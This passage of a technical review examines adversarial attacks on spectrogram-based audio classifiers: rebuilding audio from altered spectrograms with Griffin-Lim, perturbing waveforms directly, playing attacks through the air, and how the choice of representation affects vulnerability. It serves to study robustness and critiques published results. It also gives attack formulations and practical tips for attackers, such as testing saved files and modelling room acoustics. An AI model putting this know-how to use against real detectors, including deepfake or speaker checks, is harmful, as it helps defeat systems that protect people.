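Esmaeilpour and colleagues, whose attacks on spectrogram images appeared in the previous section, describe spectrograms and audio signals as "bijectively convertible", meaning that every signal has its own spectrogram and every spectrogram belongs to exactly one signal. They argue that an attacker who can only submit audio could therefore rebuild a sound from an adversarial spectrogram without technical difficulty. The system would then turn the sound back into a spectrogram that contains the perturbation.

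The first half of the claim is nearly true for STFT magnitudes. *STFT Phase Retrieval* (2015) proves that the magnitudes determine almost every signal up to a global phase if the slices overlap and the window contains no zeros. For real sounds, changing the global phase can only flip the sign of every sample. Exceptions include two sounds separated by a silence longer than a slice, because flipping the sign of only one of them leaves every magnitude the same. *Phase Retrieval* (2015) explains that without overlap, the magnitudes fail to identify most one-dimensional signals.

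Most arrays of magnitudes are not the spectrogram of any signal, so an altered spectrogram may not match any sound exactly. If the front end also pools the frequencies into mel bands, the result is no longer enough to determine the signal. MFCCs, one of the three representations that Esmaeilpour and colleagues attack, usually discard still more information.

Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, had already noted that rebuilding audio from a spectrogram without the phase distorts the signal. For STFT spectrograms, they avoided the distortion by saving the original recording's phases. For mel spectrograms, they had to estimate the phases, and even unaltered music came back with an average SNR of only 8.71 dB. That figure may overstate the damage to the spectrogram, because phase changes that the front end ignores also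 lower the SNR, but they still found the rebuilt music too noisy to use in their test of attacks on audio.

### Griffin-Lim reconstruction

The usual way to estimate missing phases is an algorithm that Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim published in 1984. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm*, a textbook chapter with code, explains why it can work. A single magnitude contains no information about its phase. But overlapping slices share many samples, and the window makes nearby frequencies share information too, so only some combinations of phases fit all the magnitudes at once.

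Let A be the array of target magnitudes. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting phase for every cell, usually at random. An attacker who has the original recording can use its phases instead.
2. Combine the phases with A and convert each column into a short slice of sound. Overlapping slices will usually disagree about the samples they share.
3. Merge the slices into one waveform by taking a weighted average wherever they overlap.
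4. Compute the STFT of this waveform. The averaging has changed both the magnitudes and the phases.
5. Keep the new phases, put the magnitudes in A back, and return to step 2.

*Signal Reconstruction from Mel-spectrogram Based on Bi-level Consistency* (2023) writes each round as two projections:

Xₖ₊₁ = P_C(P_A(Xₖ)), where P_A(X) = A · X / |X| and P_C(X) = STFT(inverse STFT(X))

P_A restores the target magnitudes without changing the phases, and P_C replaces the array with one that a waveform can produce. An attacker who starts from a log-mel spectrogram must first undo the logarithm and estimate the full set of STFT magnitudes from the mel bands. This adds another source of error, because many sets of magnitudes fit the same bands.

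The algorithm returns a waveform, and the spectrogram of that waveform generally differs from A. *unlocbox note 007*, a technical note from the Swiss university EPFL, measures the mismatch as a signal-to-noise ratio between magnitudes:

spectral SNR = −10 · log₁₀(‖ |STFT(x)| − A ‖² / ‖A‖²)

An attack survives only if the reconstruction error does not cancel the perturbation's effect on the network. More rounds don't guarantee this, because the algorithm converges only to a local minimum of the mismatch, as *GLA-Grad++* (2025) notes. In Aalto University's examples, after 16 rounds the code had recovered a high tone reasonably well but was stuck on a low one that completed less than a full cycle in each slice. Both examples used magnitudes from real signals. Adversarial spectrograms are artificially created, and *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude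 spectrograms* (2018) points out that such spectrograms may never produce high-quality audio, however long the algorithm runs.

### Altering the spectrogram and then rebuilding the sound

*Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) describes an early attack of this kind, on music genre classifiers trained from random weights. Their input was an array of STFT magnitudes, without mel pooling or a logarithm. Fully connected networks took one column at a time, while a convolutional network took 100 columns, or about 2.35 seconds.

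Instead of waiting until the end to rebuild the sound, Kereliuk and colleagues corrected the array after every gradient step. They moved the magnitudes in the direction that favoured a chosen wrong label and set any negative values to zero. They then attached the original recording's phases, converted the array to a waveform and computed its STFT, which amounts to a single Griffin-Lim round. If the change was too large, they blended the result W with the original magnitudes X:

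X′ = (W + νX) / (1 + ν)

Here ν is just large enough to bring the change within the limit. This last step can undo some of the correction, because W and X come from real sounds with different phases, and the average of two such magnitude arrays may not match any sound.

Kereliuk and colleagues tested the attack on the Latin Music Database, a collection of 3,229 tracks in ten genres, with practically no limit on the size of the change. The single-column network's accuracy fell from 63% to 3% at an average SNR of 37.8 dB. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 63% to 21%, and this took far larger changes, with an average SNR of 9.6 dB. They conclude that the convolutional network is more robust. However, an attacker with no limit could replace the track with one from another genre, so the remaining 21% suggests that the search sometimes got stuck before finding a change that worked.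 Adding adversarial examples to the training data barely helped, as the attack still reduced the two networks' accuracy to 6% and 21%.

The attack also affected a classifier it did not target. Kereliuk and colleagues fed features from a single-column network to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The attack reduced the random forest's accuracy on GTZAN from 49% to chance, at an average SNR of 23 dB. The researchers could hear the changes but considered the distortion very minor. The pitches, rhythms and lyrics stayed the same.

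Kereliuk and colleagues do not report accuracy on unaltered music put through the same conversion. This omission matters little here, because converting an unaltered spectrogram with its original phases gives back the same spectrogram.

Koerich and colleagues rebuilt the sound only after finishing the attack. They cut GTZAN clips into overlapping five-second segments and trained two networks, one with four convolutional layers that took STFT or mel spectrograms and one that took the waveform directly. Both started from random weights, except that the second had a fixed first layer of filters that imitate the inner ear. They then altered the spectrograms to fool the first network, rebuilt audio from the altered STFT spectrograms and gave it to the second.

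| Network and input | Unaltered | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram network, STFT | 75.84% | 17.35% | 11.58% |
| Spectrogram network, mel | 81.87% | 19.32% | 12.09% |
| Waveform network, audio rebuilt from STFT | 78.29% | 27.91% | 33.35% |

Koerich and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy from 81.87% to 12.09% on mel spectrograms, which they never turned back into sound for a classifier. They measured the drop from 78.29% to 27.91% on audio, which they rebuilt with the saved phases rather than with Griffin-Lim. The 78.29% is the control, the waveform network's accuracy on audio rebuilt from unaltered spectrograms, although the paper's abstract gives it as the accuracy on original audio. The network scored 77.99% on the original recordings, so rebuilding the audio did not itself reduce accuracy.

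Koerich and colleagues do not report converting the rebuilt audio back into a spectrogram with the STFT and testing it on the network they had attacked. Their experiment therefore shows that the rebuilt audio disturbs a different network, but not how much of the original attack survives conversion to audio and back.

Some of the drop could also be a reaction to ordinary noise. BIM fooled the spectrogram network more often than FGSM, but FGSM did more harm to the waveform network, and its perturbation was louder (an SNR of 14.62 dB against 20.19 dB). A test with random noise at the same levels would have helped to separate the two explanations. White noise at 20 dB fooled Subramanian and colleagues' classifiers only 21% of the time, which suggests that noise doesn't explain all of the drop, but their networks and sounds were different.

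Four people listened to pairs of original and altered clips over desktop speakers and on average noticed a difference in every pair. Most described it as a small background noise that did not change the genre.

Both studies used slices that overlap by half, which gives roughly one magnitude per sample. Koerich and colleagues' spectrograms have 257 frequencies and 431 slices, or 110,767 magnitudes for 110,250 samples. These magnitudes still depend on one another, but heavier overlap would put tighter limits on which changes an attacker can keep. One of Koerich and colleagues' arguments for attacking spectrograms is that audio has too many dimensions to attack quickly. That argument applies to their mel spectrograms, which have 27,584 values, but not to their STFT spectrograms, which have about as many values as the audio has samples.

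A newer option is to replace Griffin-Lim with a neural vocoder, a network that turns acoustic features into a waveform. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack on speech recognition that alters the features and then uses a vocoder to produce the audio.

### Altering the waveform directly

An attacker who backpropagates the gradient to the waveform doesn't need to reconstruct audio from an altered spectrogram, because every candidate is already a waveform. The attack is therefore limited to spectrograms that the front end can produce.

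Subramanian and colleagues attacked all five of their classifiers this way. The fifth takes the waveform instead of a log-mel spectrogram, which allows a comparison between the two kinds of input.

| Classifier | Input | Test accuracy | DeepFool: success, SNR | Carlini–Wagner: success, SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Log-mel | 80.9% | 100%, 52.5 dB | 100%, 52.1 dB |
| CRNN | Log-mel | 84.4% | 100%, 49.4 dB | 100%, 50.6 dB |
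| GCNN | Log-mel | 84.4% | 100%, 51.0 dB | 100%, 51.3 dB |
| DenseNet | Log-mel | 89.9% | 99.6%, 55.4 dB | 99.6%, 55.7 dB |
| DenseNet | Waveform | 86.1% | 100%, 41.8 dB | 98.0%, 45.6 dB |

VGG13 is a plain convolutional network, CRNN adds a recurrent layer that tracks changes over time, and GCNN adds gates that control which features pass through. To fool the waveform DenseNet, DeepFool needed perturbations with about five times the amplitude it needed for the log-mel DenseNet, and Carlini–Wagner needed about three times. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that classifiers working on raw audio might be more robust.

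The evidence for this is thin because the two DenseNets are the only matched pair. Their designs are related, but they differ in accuracy and in the features they learned, and retraining either one from new random weights could change the gap. The log-mel classifiers differ from each other by up to 6 dB for DeepFool and 5 dB for Carlini–Wagner. The waveform DenseNet is 7.6 dB and 5 dB below the least vulnerable of them, respectively, so the gap between input types is not much larger than the differences within one type. The pair does show that a waveform input gives little protection against an attacker who knows the weights, since the attacks still succeeded at least 98% of the time.

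The log-mel DenseNet assigned the wrong label an average probability of 0.92 after Carlini–Wagner but only 0.50 after DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary. A small later change to the sound is therefore more likely to undo a DeepFool attack. The wrong labels made little acoustic sense. DeepFool most often produced "Tearing", and Carlini–Wagner most often produced "Telephone".

Subramanian and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on 36 recordings of six instruments. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations had average SNRs between 93 and 109 dB, making them far quieter than the untargeted ones. This is surprising because targeted attacks are usually harder, and the researchers don't explain it. Such perturbations may also be too quiet to store in a 16-bit audio file, where rounding alone limits the SNR to about 98 dB for a tone at full volume and about 58 dB for a tone 40 dB quieter.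 The untargeted perturbations would survive rounding in a loud clip, but rounding could degrade them in a very quiet one. An attacker who plans to upload a file should therefore test the saved version.

Attacks need louder perturbations when they must also control when a sound appears to occur. In *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked two detectors that mark the start and end of each sound. They altered the waveform to insert or delete three-second events and penalised changes to the rest of the output. The attack changed 81.8% of the targeted output in a convolutional recurrent network, for which they mention no pretraining, at an SNR of 20.2 dB. It changed 91.8% in ATST-SED, a transformer pretrained on audio, at 13.6 dB. These SNRs are much lower than those in the table above, but the comparison is loose because Su and colleagues capped the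 largest change to any sample instead of searching for the quietest perturbation.

### Playing the attack through the air

Playing the sound aloud changes it before it reaches the front end. The loudspeaker strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, the room adds echoes, and the microphone picks up background noise. The attacker also can't choose where the recorder divides the sound into slices, whereas in an uploaded file the slices begin at known samples.

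Playing a complete altered recording keeps the original sound and the perturbation aligned, but a perturbation played alone over a live sound has to match that sound's phase at the microphone. A 1 kHz wave in air is about 34 cm long, so making the perturbation's path 17 cm longer reverses its phase at that frequency, and a wave meant to raise the power in a spectrogram cell may lower it. At 8 kHz, about 2 cm is enough to reverse the phase.

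Attackers can prepare for these distortions by including them in the search. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), an attack on speech recognition, uses impulse responses, which are recordings of how a place and its equipment respond to a very short click. Convolving a sound with an impulse response h imitates playing the sound there. In simplified form, the attacker minimises

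average over h of L(f(h ⋆ (x + B(δ))), t)

where t is the target output and B keeps only the part of the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. The result has to work across many recorded environments, not just one. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) instead uses a neural network to simulate playback and recording when attacking systems that verify a speaker's identity.

A playback test needs a clean recording, played and re-recorded in the same way, as a control. Re-recording alone can cause errors that a researcher could easily mistake for a successful attack. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played and re-recorded synthetic speech with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, without adversarial perturbation. The best detector's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it misclassifies real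 and fake speech equally often, rose from 4.7% to 18.2%.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* includes that control. The test used 100 English utterances from three speakers, played indoors to a phone facing the loudspeaker. The speech recogniser's word error rate was 7.45% for clean playback and 78.23% for the altered versions. The volume and position stayed fixed, so the result gives little evidence about other rooms or distances. It does show that an attack on a speech recogniser can survive feature changes, reconstruction and playback in sequence, but the test did not cover image networks. Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) report in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* that attacks on CLAP, a family of public models that link sound with text, have also survived re-recording outdoors.

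Nobody seems to have published a test that plays adversarial audio through a loudspeaker to an ImageNet-pretrained spectrogram classifier. The closest experiment is a simulation in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin, 2024). In the simulation, a submarine emits a tone, and a second device emits a perturbing signal to stop an underwater detector from recognising it. The detector turns the combined sound into a decibel spectrogram and passes it to VGG-19, Inception V3 or GoogLeNet. All three networks started from ImageNet weights, and Bassett and colleagues retrained only their final layers.

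One study calculated how sound travels through a 100-metre square of open water and included this in the gradient calculation. Because the wave equation is linear, it could solve the slow part once and reuse the result as a matrix, which made each gradient calculation roughly 90 to 120 times faster. The search adjusted the signal emitted by a second device, so every candidate was already a sound and didn't need to be reconstructed from a spectrogram. Another constraint kept the signal within a frequency band that a real speaker could produce.

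| Network | Accuracy without the perturbing signal | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.75% | 0% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.50% | 0% |
| VGG-19 | 95.88% | 0.125% |

In one example, a signal with a tenth of the submarine's amplitude lowered Inception V3's confidence that a submarine was present from 99% to 0.01%. Attacks can therefore fool ImageNet-pretrained networks even after passing through a physical medium and an STFT, at least when the attacker can model both accurately.

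The simulation made the attack easier in several ways. The task was only to tell pure tones of up to 400 Hz from higher ones, and the water had no surface or seabed to create echoes. The submarine, the second device and the detector stayed still on one straight line, and the attacker knew their exact positions. Bassett and colleagues also computed a separate signal for each noisy spectrogram, so the attacker effectively knew the background noise in advance. They did not develop signals that work regardless of the noise, leaving that to future research.

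## How the choice of spectrogram affects vulnerability

A developer can feed the same image network STFT spectrograms, log-mel spectrograms, MFCCs or wavelet images. Each representation gives the network different features, so the choice might make a classifier easier or harder to fool. To compare them fairly, researchers would train the same network design on each representation and attack every version with the same budget.

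Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020) made the most detailed comparison of this kind in *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness*, although they did not hold the budget fixed. They later added mel spectrograms and a test of colour coding when they expanded it into the 2022 paper whose attacks on spectrogram images appeared in earlier sections.

### One network, three representations

Esmaeilpour and colleagues use ResNet-18 in their main experiments. They describe their networks as pretrained, and the standard public weights for ResNet-18 come from ImageNet. They replaced the first and last layers and tuned a separate copy of the network for each version of each representation. Replacing the first layer may have discarded the filters learned from photographs, depending on how they initialised the new layer.

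The experiments used ESC-10, ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, with four pitch-shifted copies of each recording added to enlarge the training data. Every spectrogram was then resized to 128 by 128 pixels using bilinear interpolation. The networks were trained and tuned on 70% of the clips, and their accuracy was measured on the other 30%.

Six white-box attacks then altered the images: FGSM, DeepFool, BIM-a, BIM-b, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner. FGSM, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner targeted a randomly chosen wrong label. None of the six had to produce a playable sound.

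Esmaeilpour and colleagues measure vulnerability in two ways. The first is a fooling score between 0 and 1, which they describe as an average fooling rate expressed as the area under a ROC curve. Because the score is an area under a curve, 0.95 does not necessarily mean that 95% of the altered images fooled the network. The second is the number of times the attack computed a gradient for a batch of images. The table gives both for the most accurate model of each kind.

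| Dataset | Representation | Accuracy | FGSM score | Carlini–Wagner score | BIM-a gradients | DeepFool gradients | Carlini–Wagner gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-10 | MFCC, 8 kHz | 73.23% | 0.982 | 0.991 | 65 | 74 | 1,346 |
| ESC-10 | STFT, 1,024 points | 85.17% | 0.982 | 0.991 | 91 | 129 | 2,008 |
| ESC-10 | DWT, 8 kHz | 85.67% | 0.946 | 0.948 | 612 | 429 | 4,205 |
| ESC-50 | MFCC, 16 kHz | 70.21% | 0.985 | 0.967 | 209 | 248 | 2,639 |
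| ESC-50 | STFT, 1,024 points | 84.49% | 0.988 | 0.990 | 267 | 331 | 2,353 |
| ESC-50 | DWT, 16 kHz | 85.97% | 0.938 | 0.924 | 628 | 409 | 4,575 |
| UrbanSound8K | MFCC, 8 kHz | 71.25% | 0.991 | 0.971 | 317 | 326 | 2,791 |
| UrbanSound8K | STFT, 2,048 points | 92.23% | 0.990 | 0.967 | 602 | 643 | 3,342 |
| UrbanSound8K | DWT, 8 kHz | 94.70% | 0.940 | 0.932 | 841 | 761 | 4,684 |

The MFCC models were 12 to 21 percentage points less accurate than the STFT models, while the DWT models were only 0.5 to 2.5 points more accurate. On ESC-10, 30% of the recordings and their copies comes to about 600 clips, so a half-point lead is about three clips.

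On all three datasets, each of the five iterative attacks needed more gradient computations against the DWT models than against models using either of the other two spectrograms. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed about twice as many against DWT as against STFT on the two ESC datasets, and 1.4 times as many on UrbanSound8K.

This extra work would hardly stop an attacker who has the weights. Assuming a gradient for a batch of 200 images takes a tenth of a second, which is plausible for this network, Carlini–Wagner would take about two minutes against the ESC-10 MFCC model and seven against the DWT model, or about two seconds per clip in the slower case. An attacker who doesn't mind a larger perturbation can use FGSM, which takes one gradient and still scores at least 0.938 against every model in the table. The difference could matter more to a black-box attacker who has to estimate each gradient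 by querying the classifier many times, but these counts come from white-box attacks.

The network design made little difference to the fooling scores. Attacks could score above 0.95 on ResNet-34, ResNet-56, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Among ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, attacks on ResNet-18 needed the most gradients and attacks on AlexNet the fewest.

### Sampling rate, FFT size and other settings

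Changing the settings of a single representation had smaller effects. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the average fooling score across the six attacks.

| Setting | ESC-10 | ESC-50 | UrbanSound8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC, 8 kHz | 73.23%, 0.967 | 69.89%, 0.946 | 71.25%, 0.975 |
| MFCC, 16 kHz | 72.15%, 0.942 | 70.21%, 0.979 | 70.81%, 0.939 |
| MFCC, 22.05 kHz | 72.06%, 0.937 | 69.97%, 0.943 | 69.57%, 0.936 |
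| MFCC, 24 kHz | 70.13%, 0.933 | 67.25%, 0.937 | 69.33%, 0.927 |
| STFT, 512 points | 82.41%, 0.967 | 82.44%, 0.963 | 90.58%, 0.955 |
| STFT, 1,024 points | 85.17%, 0.974 | 84.49%, 0.978 | 91.74%, 0.963 |
| STFT, 2,048 points | 80.56%, 0.941 | 83.12%, 0.967 | 92.23%, 0.967 |
| DWT, 8 kHz | 85.67%, 0.938 | 80.34%, 0.928 | 94.70%, 0.934 |
| DWT, 16 kHz | 82.04%, 0.921 | 85.97%, 0.930 | 91.83%, 0.928 |

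Audio sampled at 8 kHz can contain frequencies only up to 4 kHz, and audio sampled at 24 kHz up to 12 kHz. With MFCCs, the lowest sampling rate gave the best accuracy on ESC-10 and UrbanSound8K, and 16 kHz was slightly better on ESC-50. Esmaeilpour and colleagues comment that a low rate makes useful features harder to learn because it removes high frequencies, but this doesn't fit the results on ESC-10 and UrbanSound8K. In the 2022 version, they say instead that removing high frequencies helps. Most of the differences in accuracy are too small to need an explanation. With 600 test clips and 73% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.8 points even if all the clips are independent, and the pitch-shifted copies are not.

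The FFT size sets how many samples each slice of the STFT covers. A size of 1,024 gave the highest accuracy on ESC-10 and ESC-50, and 2,048 did on UrbanSound8K. Within each slice, a window half as long as the FFT worked best on ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, and a full-length window worked best on ESC-10. Resizing discards much of the extra detail from a larger FFT, since a 2,048-point FFT produces 1,025 frequencies and the network receives 128 rows.

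For MFCCs, the number of coefficients mattered more than the sampling rate. Models with 13 coefficients were 14% less accurate than models with at least 20, and attacks on them needed fewer gradients to reach a fooling score of 0.9. Turning off the normalisation of the cosine transform lowered accuracy by 7% and the number of gradients needed for an attack by 8.5%. Cepstral filtering multiplies each coefficient by a sine-shaped weight to reduce the influence of the higher ones. Mild filtering or none worked best, and very strong filtering cut accuracy to about 48%.

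A wavelet image also depends on the shape of the short wave that the analyst stretches and shifts. Esmaeilpour and colleagues compared three shapes: the Haar wavelet, a square step; the Mexican hat, a smooth bump with a dip on each side; and the complex Morlet, a wave that fades in and out.

| Wavelet | ESC-10: accuracy, fooling score | ESC-50: accuracy, fooling score | UrbanSound8K: accuracy, fooling score |
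|---|---|---|---|
| Haar | 82.14%, 0.951 | 83.08%, 0.922 | 91.22%, 0.962 |
| Mexican hat | 84.51%, 0.942 | 84.33%, 0.934 | 93.48%, 0.956 |
| Complex Morlet | 85.67%, 0.956 | 85.97%, 0.954 | 95.17%, 0.961 |

The complex Morlet wavelet was the most accurate on every dataset, by 1.2 to 1.7 points. It was also the easiest to fool on the two ESC datasets, but on UrbanSound8K the least accurate wavelet, Haar, had a slightly higher fooling score.

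Colour is the last choice before the image reaches the network. The attacks treat a spectrogram as an 8-bit colour image with values up to 255. An earlier paper from the same group, *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), drew wavelet spectrograms on linear and logarithmic scales, because the scale determines which parts of the sound stand out. In the 2022 version, the team also converted images from red, green and blue to HSV, which describes each pixel by its hue, saturation and brightness. The HSV models had lower fooling scores but were also less accurate.

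The HSV result is weak evidence that colour coding protects a classifier. Converting to HSV is reversible, apart from rounding and the undefined hue of grey pixels, so it doesn't remove the details that an attack exploits. But it changes the effect of a given perturbation budget. Hue is an angle whose scale starts and ends at the same red, so changing it by a given number of levels alters the colour differently from changing the red channel by the same number.

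### Are more accurate classifiers easier to fool?

Esmaeilpour and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness are inversely related. Their fooling scores fit this claim closely among models that share a representation and a dataset. The table of settings contains nine such groups, and in all nine the most accurate model also has the highest average fooling score. If the rankings were random, this would happen in all nine groups about once in 14,000 tries. In 29 of the 30 pairs of models within these groups, the more accurate model has the higher score. The exception is a pair of MFCC models on ESC-50 whose accuracies differ by 0.08 points.

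The team offers two explanations but tested neither. The first is that the result of an attack depends on how the attacker tunes it, for example on the number of iterations. The second is that an accurate network separates the classes more sharply, which gives the attacker a wider area to search for weak points near the boundaries. This second explanation is hard to reconcile with the usual view that an input far from a boundary needs a larger change to cross it.

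The number of gradients an attack needs does not follow the same pattern. Of the nine most accurate models, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed the most gradients in their group for three, the fewest for three and an intermediate number for the other three. Keeping only 13 coefficients, turning off normalisation and leaving out the pitch-shifted copies each reduced both accuracy and the number of gradients needed. The inverse relation between accuracy and robustness therefore depends on measuring robustness by the fooling score.

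Across representations, too, higher accuracy doesn't always come with a higher fooling score. Averaged over all settings, the STFT models are more accurate than the MFCC models (85.9% against 70.5%) and have a higher fooling score (0.964 against 0.947). But the DWT models are the most accurate, at 86.8%, and have the lowest fooling score, 0.930. The best MFCC and STFT models on UrbanSound8K are also an exception. The STFT model is 21 points more accurate, but its average fooling score is slightly lower (0.967 against 0.975).

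Results on bird sounds also count against a general rule that more accurate classifiers are less robust. Heinrich and colleagues found that adversarial training improved bird classifiers' performance on recordings unlike their training data. So a developer can't tell from two classifiers' accuracies which is more robust, and has no good reason to choose the less accurate one for security.

### Why the fooling scores can't rank the representations

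Of the 162 fooling scores for the settings in the main comparison, 161 are above 0.9. Reaching that score was almost a requirement of the experiment. Several of the study's charts plot the effort needed to reach 0.9, and FGSM and BIM had a minimum ε of 0.001 but no fixed maximum. In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) state more explicitly that, in a related experiment, they allowed each attack as much budget as it needed to pass 0.9. Small differences above 0.9 are therefore weak evidence of which classifier resists attacks better.

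FGSM's scores also suggest that the perturbation budgets were large. FGSM takes only a single step, but it scores higher than Carlini–Wagner in five of the nine rows of the first table. Carlini–Wagner was far more successful than FGSM in Subramanian and colleagues' tests on waveforms, which held FGSM to a fixed SNR.

The tables give gradient counts, which are less informative than the size of the perturbation, especially for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. A high count could mean that the decision boundary is far away, but also that the steps are small or the gradients misleading. BIM-a's count comes closest to measuring distance, because the attack stops at the first wrong label. On ESC-10, BIM-a used 612 gradients against DWT and 91 against STFT, which would suggest that the DWT boundary is farther away if every step had the same size. In the printed formula, however, the step equals the budget,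 and the budget varied.

The study also does not isolate the effect of the wavelet transform. Esmaeilpour and colleagues mention an additional logarithmic scaling only for the DWT images, and their STFT formula squares the magnitudes while their DWT formula does not. They tested the DWT at 8 and 16 kHz but did not repeat this comparison for the STFT. Any of these differences could affect how much a pixel's value must change to alter the network's prediction.

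Some figures are inconsistent. The text gives 8 kHz as the better DWT sampling rate for ESC-50, but the table lists 80.34% at 8 kHz and 85.97% at 16 kHz. The table is probably right, because the comparison of wavelets repeats the 85.97% and Alfonso Sallo and colleagues later used 16 kHz for that collection. The inconsistency in the fooling scores matters more. The complex Morlet models score between 0.954 and 0.961 in the comparison of wavelets, but the most accurate DWT models, which use the same wavelet, average between 0.930 and 0.938 in the comparison of sampling rates. That gap is about half of DWT's advantage over STFT on the ESC collections and most of it on UrbanSound8K.

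The pitch-shifted copies may have inflated the accuracies. If the team split the clips at random after making the copies, more than 99% of test clips would have at least one other version of the same recording in the training and tuning data. UrbanSound8K has a similar problem even without copies, because many of its clips come from the same longer recordings and only the official folds keep those clips together. ResNet-18 reached 94.70% on UrbanSound8K, about ten points more than the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet that Palanisamy and colleagues tested on the official folds. ESC-50 shows no such inflation, so the copies alone can't explain the gap. The attack batches also came from the entire dataset, including clips the networks had trained on.

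Finally, all these attacks alter the spectrogram image rather than the audio. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) reports that, with ε = 10, nearly 100% of the altered spectrograms fooled fake-speech detectors when fed to them directly, but the success rate fell significantly once the attackers rebuilt the audio from the spectrograms. If some representations lose more of the perturbation in this step than others, the one that is easiest to attack as an image may not be the easiest to attack through audio.

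Esmaeilpour and colleagues also attacked networks that take the waveform as input. Accuracy fell by 30% on average, and multiplying the altered sound by a small random number restored the correct label. They did not test their spectrogram classifiers against attacks on the waveform, the comparison that would matter most to someone uploading a file.

### Comparisons with a fixed budget

Alfonso Sallo and colleagues compared STFT and DWT spectrograms under the same limit on perturbation size, but only for adversarially trained networks. They used six pretrained designs: GoogLeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-56. ResNet-56 is not one of the usual ImageNet sizes, so its starting weights may have come from another image collection. Five white-box attacks and one black-box attack changed the spectrogram images by an ℓ2 distance of at most 3.

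| Network | ESC-50, STFT | ESC-50, DWT | UrbanSound8K, STFT | UrbanSound8K, DWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 53.12 | 55.68 | 56.09 | 58.98 |
| AlexNet | 50.97 | 51.03 | 53.24 | 51.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.13 | 52.56 | 54.08 | 53.59 |
| ResNet-34 | 55.31 | 54.18 | 55.91 | 54.40 |
| ResNet-56 | 53.87 | 52.26 | 57.30 | 55.86 |
| VGG-16 | 51.05 | 52.23 | 54.35 | 53.66 |

These are fooling scores in percent, so lower is better. DWT did better in seven of the twelve comparisons and STFT in five, and both average 53.9% over all twelve. DWT's apparent advantage in the earlier study is absent here, though adversarial training could have removed a difference that existed before the training.

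Before adversarial training, DWT was more accurate than STFT in ten of the twelve comparisons, but never by more than 2.6 points. ResNet-18 reached only 67.06% on the ESC-50 wavelet images, compared with 85.97% in the main study, although the same research group ran both experiments with the same wavelet and pitch-shifting scales. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues describe fine-tuning only the input and output layers, which may explain the gap. They also used far larger images, 1,568 by 768 pixels. Differences in training can evidently change accuracy much more than the choice between STFT and DWT.

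The same study contains indirect evidence on the constant-Q transform. This transform spaces its frequency bands at equal musical intervals and uses longer time slices for low notes, so it divides time and frequency much as a wavelet transform does. The team used it to compute tonnetz features, which describe the harmony of a sound, and attached them to the STFT and DWT images. Adding these features lowered the average fooling score across the six networks in two of the four cases and raised it in the other two. These results don't show how a classifier would fare with a constant-Q spectrogram as its only input.

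For mel spectrograms, the closest comparison is Koerich and colleagues' test on music, which used one small network design with random starting weights. Both attacks left the mel and STFT versions about equally inaccurate. The mel input had 64 rows and the STFT input 257, so having about a quarter as many rows gave no visible protection. But both models were wrong on almost everything, so the test couldn't detect a moderate difference in robustness. Testing a series of smaller limits on the size of the perturbation would have been more useful.

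In *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, Shah and Raj (2024) attacked the waveform and compared front ends at several fixed SNRs. Under PGD, log-mel spectrograms did worst at every SNR they compared. Plain log spectrograms, without mel pooling, did second best. The models combined attention with convolution and were trained for speech recognition, so the results may not carry over to image networks.

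The best was a new front end called DoGSpec, which imitates the way a response to one frequency in the ear can suppress the response to its neighbours. Each band starts with a filter that gathers energy around one frequency, G₁, and subtracts a wider version of the same filter, G_α:

G_d[i, j] = G₁[i, j] − G_α[i, j]

where i is the band and j the STFT frequency. Energy at the centre raises the band's value, and energy just to either side lowers it. After scaling each filter, the front end takes a cube root instead of a logarithm. A cube root rises less steeply than a logarithm near zero, which might reduce the sensitivity of quiet regions. But the gammatone spectrogram that Shah and Raj tested also uses a cube root, and it did considerably worse than both DoGSpec and the log spectrogram. The subtraction is therefore the more likely source of the benefit.

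In the smaller recogniser, a targeted attack that hides its noise under louder sounds needed an SNR of 8.6 dB against DoGSpec, 15.0 dB against the log spectrogram and 21.3 dB against log-mel. The perturbation for DoGSpec thus had about four times the amplitude of the one for log-mel. The attack still succeeded on every recording against DoGSpec, though it was tested on only ten.

DoGSpec's gain in robustness came with almost no loss of accuracy. In the same recogniser, the word error rate on unaltered speech was 5.27% with DoGSpec and 5.25% with log-mel. The plain log spectrogram was more accurate than log-mel, with an error rate of 4.66%, and more robust under PGD. These results do not support the idea that greater robustness requires lower accuracy.

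MFCCs did little to protect detectors of synthetic speech in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers attacked the waveform with the same settings for every detector. One detector took the waveform as input, and the others were ResNets that took MFCCs, log spectrograms or LFCCs, which resemble MFCCs but use evenly spaced frequency bands. The researchers mention no pretraining. Their iterative attack succeeded 92.5% of the time on average, with SNRs between 38.2 and 39.4 dB for the three spectrogram-based inputs. At that strength, the choice among these three inputs made little practical difference.

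### Auditory and learned front ends

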